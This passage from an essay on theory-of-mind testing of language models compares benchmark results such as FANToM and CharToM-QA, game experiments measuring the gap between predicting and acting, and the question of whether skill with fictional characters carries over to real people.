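| CharToM-QA, beliefs | Classic novels, about 2,000 words | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Next action | Condensed online stories, about 93 words | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The adjustment puts CharToM-QA level with SimpleToM and FANToM, although its raw score is more than ten points lower than theirs. After adjustment, ToMi's score is clearly the highest and the next-action task's is clearly the lowest. The next-action figure is the least reliable, because a model's errors on that task may not come from guessing.

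These differences don't show that GPT-5.4 lacks a general ability. A student who scores 90% on easy arithmetic and 61% on hard arithmetic may be using the same skill for both. The tests also differ in text length and in the quality of their answer keys. A better check is whether a model that beats another on one test also beats it on the next. o3-mini beat GPT-4o by 61 points on the false-belief questions of the reworded ToMi, but had no clear advantage on FANToM in the same set of results. Whatever raised its ToMi score didn't carry over to FANToM's conversations.

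*FANToM* (2023) was designed to catch inconsistent answers. People join and leave a conversation, and the model has to say what an absent person believes, who could answer a question, and who has heard a piece of information. Under the strictest scoring, the model gets credit only if it correctly answers all the questions about the same piece of information. Somebody who has kept track of who was present should be able to do this. People scored 87.5% on this measure, and GPT-4, the best model at the time, scored 12.3%.

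In a 2026 rerun on 174 of the 870 question sets, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. A language model graded the rerun instead of the original word-matching program. More lenient marking could account for part of the rise, but it is unlikely to explain all 55 points. The margin of error for GPT-5.5 is about 7 points, so the gap between it and the people tested in 2023 is probably real too.

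The models did better at choosing between two statements of what a person believed than at listing everyone who knew something. GPT-5.5 tended to omit people who had not explicitly shown that they knew. Claude Opus 4.8 made the opposite mistake when it treated Nathaniel as having heard Josue describe volunteering in Ecuador, although Nathaniel joined the conversation afterward.

A model can lose a point without making a mistake about minds. In one conversation, Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who leaves. Nina then comes in, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes Nina doesn't know about the tradition. A model answered that he believes she does, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena, and this answer is at least as good as the one in the key.

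### Predicting people and responding to them

All of these tests ask a model about other people's minds but don't give it a chance to act on its answers. In *Position*, a paper whose full title calls theory-of-mind benchmarks "broken", Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish "literal" theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, think or feel, from "functional" theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to them. Testers assume that a person who can predict an opponent's next move will use the prediction.

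Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. They measured literal theory of mind by how often a model predicted the move, and functional theory of mind by its regret, the reward it missed over *T* rounds:

Regret = Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ), added up from *t* = 1 to *T*

Here *r*\*ₜ is the reward for the best response in round *t*, and *r*ₜ is the reward the model received. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so perfect play has a regret of 0 per round and random play has a regret of about 1.

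| Player | Moves predicted | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 predicted nearly all of its opponent's moves but played no better than a random player. The small DeepSeek reasoning model was poor at predicting what its opponent would do, yet it nearly always made the winning move. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the first pattern as the "knowing-doing gap". Llama 3.1-8B showed a similar gap on SimpleToM, where it recognised characters' mental states far more often than it predicted their behaviour.

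The experiment demonstrates well that a model can predict an opponent's move and still fail to choose the right response, but it is a doubtful test of theory of mind. An opponent that always plays rock needs no beliefs, and a program that only counts moves beat most of the language models. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3-70B what the opponent was about to play, it still had a regret of 0.24 per round. It had nothing left to work out about the opponent, so its difficulty must have been in choosing the winning move. Riemer and colleagues link this difficulty to the long record of earlier rounds in the prompt.

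### Tests that require action

Three studies from 2026 use more demanding tasks and mostly newer models.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also used rock-paper-scissors, but against programs that adapt to the player at three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all of them. Its scores rose as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people's scores fell slightly. In a second game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did against a program that played the employer and anticipated the employee's expectations.

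To try to find out how the players chose, Sohail and colleagues also fitted several formulas to the moves, each describing a different way of thinking about an opponent. In the employee game, the formula that best fitted both people and GPT-5 describes a player who considers how each choice will change what the employer expects. This is as close as any of these studies comes to comparing *f* with *f*′, but the formula did not fully reproduce GPT-5's behaviour. A simulated player using it changed its choice in 43% of rounds, while GPT-5 did so in 53%. In rock-paper-scissors, different formulas fitted people and GPT-5 best.

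In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), the model has to make somebody believe something, such as making Liam think that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. It can send characters in and out of rooms and move objects, but it can't talk to anyone. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks. It was the only one of the six models to beat the 40 human participants, who did the tasks by dragging figures on a screen.

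Each task had a twin in which the model read about the same kind of situation and answered questions. These are GPT-5's results on the false-belief tasks:

| | Achieved the goal by acting | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Answered all the questions correctly | 276 | 62 |
| Made at least one mistake | 74 | 28 |

GPT-5 achieved the goal 82% of the time when it had answered the questions correctly and 73% of the time when it hadn't, so its answers were a poor guide to which tasks it could carry out. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 52% and 31%. GPT-5 may still have used the same ability to answer the questions and carry out the tasks. It seems to have made only one attempt at each task, and if most of its errors were random, they would fall on different tasks in the two formats.

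Slater and colleagues also set the same tasks in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception. GPT-5's success rate varied by about 5 points from place to place, while people's varied by about 1. The researchers suggest that the models may rely more on associations between words. With 120 tasks in each place, though, chance alone could produce a spread of nearly 4 points.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two copies of a model can choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one plays a baker and the other a chemist, and the words are "dough", "molecule", "mixture" and "house". If each knows the other's profession, "mixture" is the natural choice. If only the baker knows both professions, the baker should choose "molecule", because the chemist has no reason to think of baking. If neither knows the other's profession,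 both should ignore their own and choose "house".

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two situations. When neither player knew the other's profession, it struggled unless instructed to think about what its partner knew. Most of the thirteen smaller models made the expected choice in only 20% to 30% of games when one player knew more. Players choosing at random would both choose the expected word in one game out of sixteen, so even these models weren't simply guessing. In the games they lost, they often confused what they knew with what their partner knew.

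Models make this same mistake when they send Mark to the phone in the next-action task, so the weakness is not limited to stories. The strongest models now do well on several tasks that require more than answering questions, which makes it harder to dismiss their scores as artifacts of the question format. But the other players in these studies were programs, copies of the same model, or figures the model directed, rather than people, who can get bored or change their minds halfway through.

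### Characters are easier to read than people

Tests based on novels and films face a further objection, because authors create characters for readers to understand. When a novelist mentions a trembling hand, it usually means something. Novelists also usually keep a character's motives consistent enough for a reader to follow, and they often start from familiar types such as the miser or the jealous husband. A model that has read thousands of novels could learn that characters who insist they aren't afraid usually are, and that a letter hidden in chapter 2 will turn up again. It might then understand fictional characters well without understanding real people equally well.

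Hu and colleagues describe a mild form of this problem in much simpler stories. Children watching a puppet show can choose what to look at, but when the scene is put into words, every detail seems to be there for a reason. If the story about the transparent bag adds that Sam can't smell or taste the contents, a reader may start to think Sam has to rely on the label. Novelists choose details far more deliberately than people who write psychology tests.

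Knowing the conventions of storytelling can raise a score or lower it. In one story that de Haan and colleagues used, a boy cleans the kitchen for his father. A packet of flour falls out of a cabinet and bursts, and the father comes in and says how clean everything is. An experienced reader will take this as sarcasm, because the flour would otherwise have little point in the story. Claude and a model called Grok-3-mini considered sarcasm but concluded that the father hadn't noticed the mess yet, and they lost marks for this answer, which was based on what he had seen. In the next-action task, by contrast, expecting every detail to matter leads to the wrong answer.

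One reply is that people learn about minds from stories too. Parents read to children about jealous sisters and frightened bears and talk about why they behave as they do. Adults learn about neighbours they have hardly met from gossip, which is a kind of story. People also rely on types when they meet strangers. The film raters sorted new characters into heroes and villains, and a tourist looking for directions picks someone who looks local and unhurried. On this view, using types doesn't rule out theory of mind in a model any more than it does in a person.

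This shows that using types can be part of theory of mind, but not that a model's skill with characters carries over to people. The tourist finds out within seconds whether the stranger is friendly, and can change plans accordingly. Readers have spent their lives making similar corrections to what they learned from books. A language model's knowledge of people doesn't come only from fiction, because it has also learned from letters, interviews and arguments on internet forums. It is unclear how much each source contributes.

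The existing results don't settle whether the models' skill depends on storytelling. Despite the genres' different conventions, Yang and colleagues found no clear differences between romance, science fiction, mystery, fantasy and children's stories. But one model had condensed all the stories and written the questions in the same way, which may have removed much of what distinguishes the genres. GPT-5's success at rock-paper-scissors is better evidence of a skill that doesn't depend on storytelling, but it concerns only the next move in a game with three options.

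Stories in which characters act against type would be a more direct test. For example, a miser's niece might ask him for money to pay a doctor, after earlier scenes that show him turning away beggars in one version and secretly paying his neighbours' debts in the other. A reader who goes only by type will expect him to refuse both times. But the miser with a kind heart is also a type, so a model could get both versions right from its knowledge of fiction. Random details would be harder to anticipate. A program could add a cough or a dropped glove to a scene, and testers could compare how often models and people treat it as a clue.

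The best evidence would come from real people, whose behaviour no author has arranged. Researchers could record ordinary conversations, ask the speakers afterwards what they had been thinking, and write questions like those in CharToM-QA. They would give the same readers and models these questions and a matching set about fictional characters. If models relied on convention more than people do, their scores should fall further than people's between the fictional set and the real one. If both fell by the same amount, the reason would be that real people are harder to read. Speakers don't always know or admit why they said something, so the answer key would contain errors, but knowledge of novels wouldn't help a model reproduce them.
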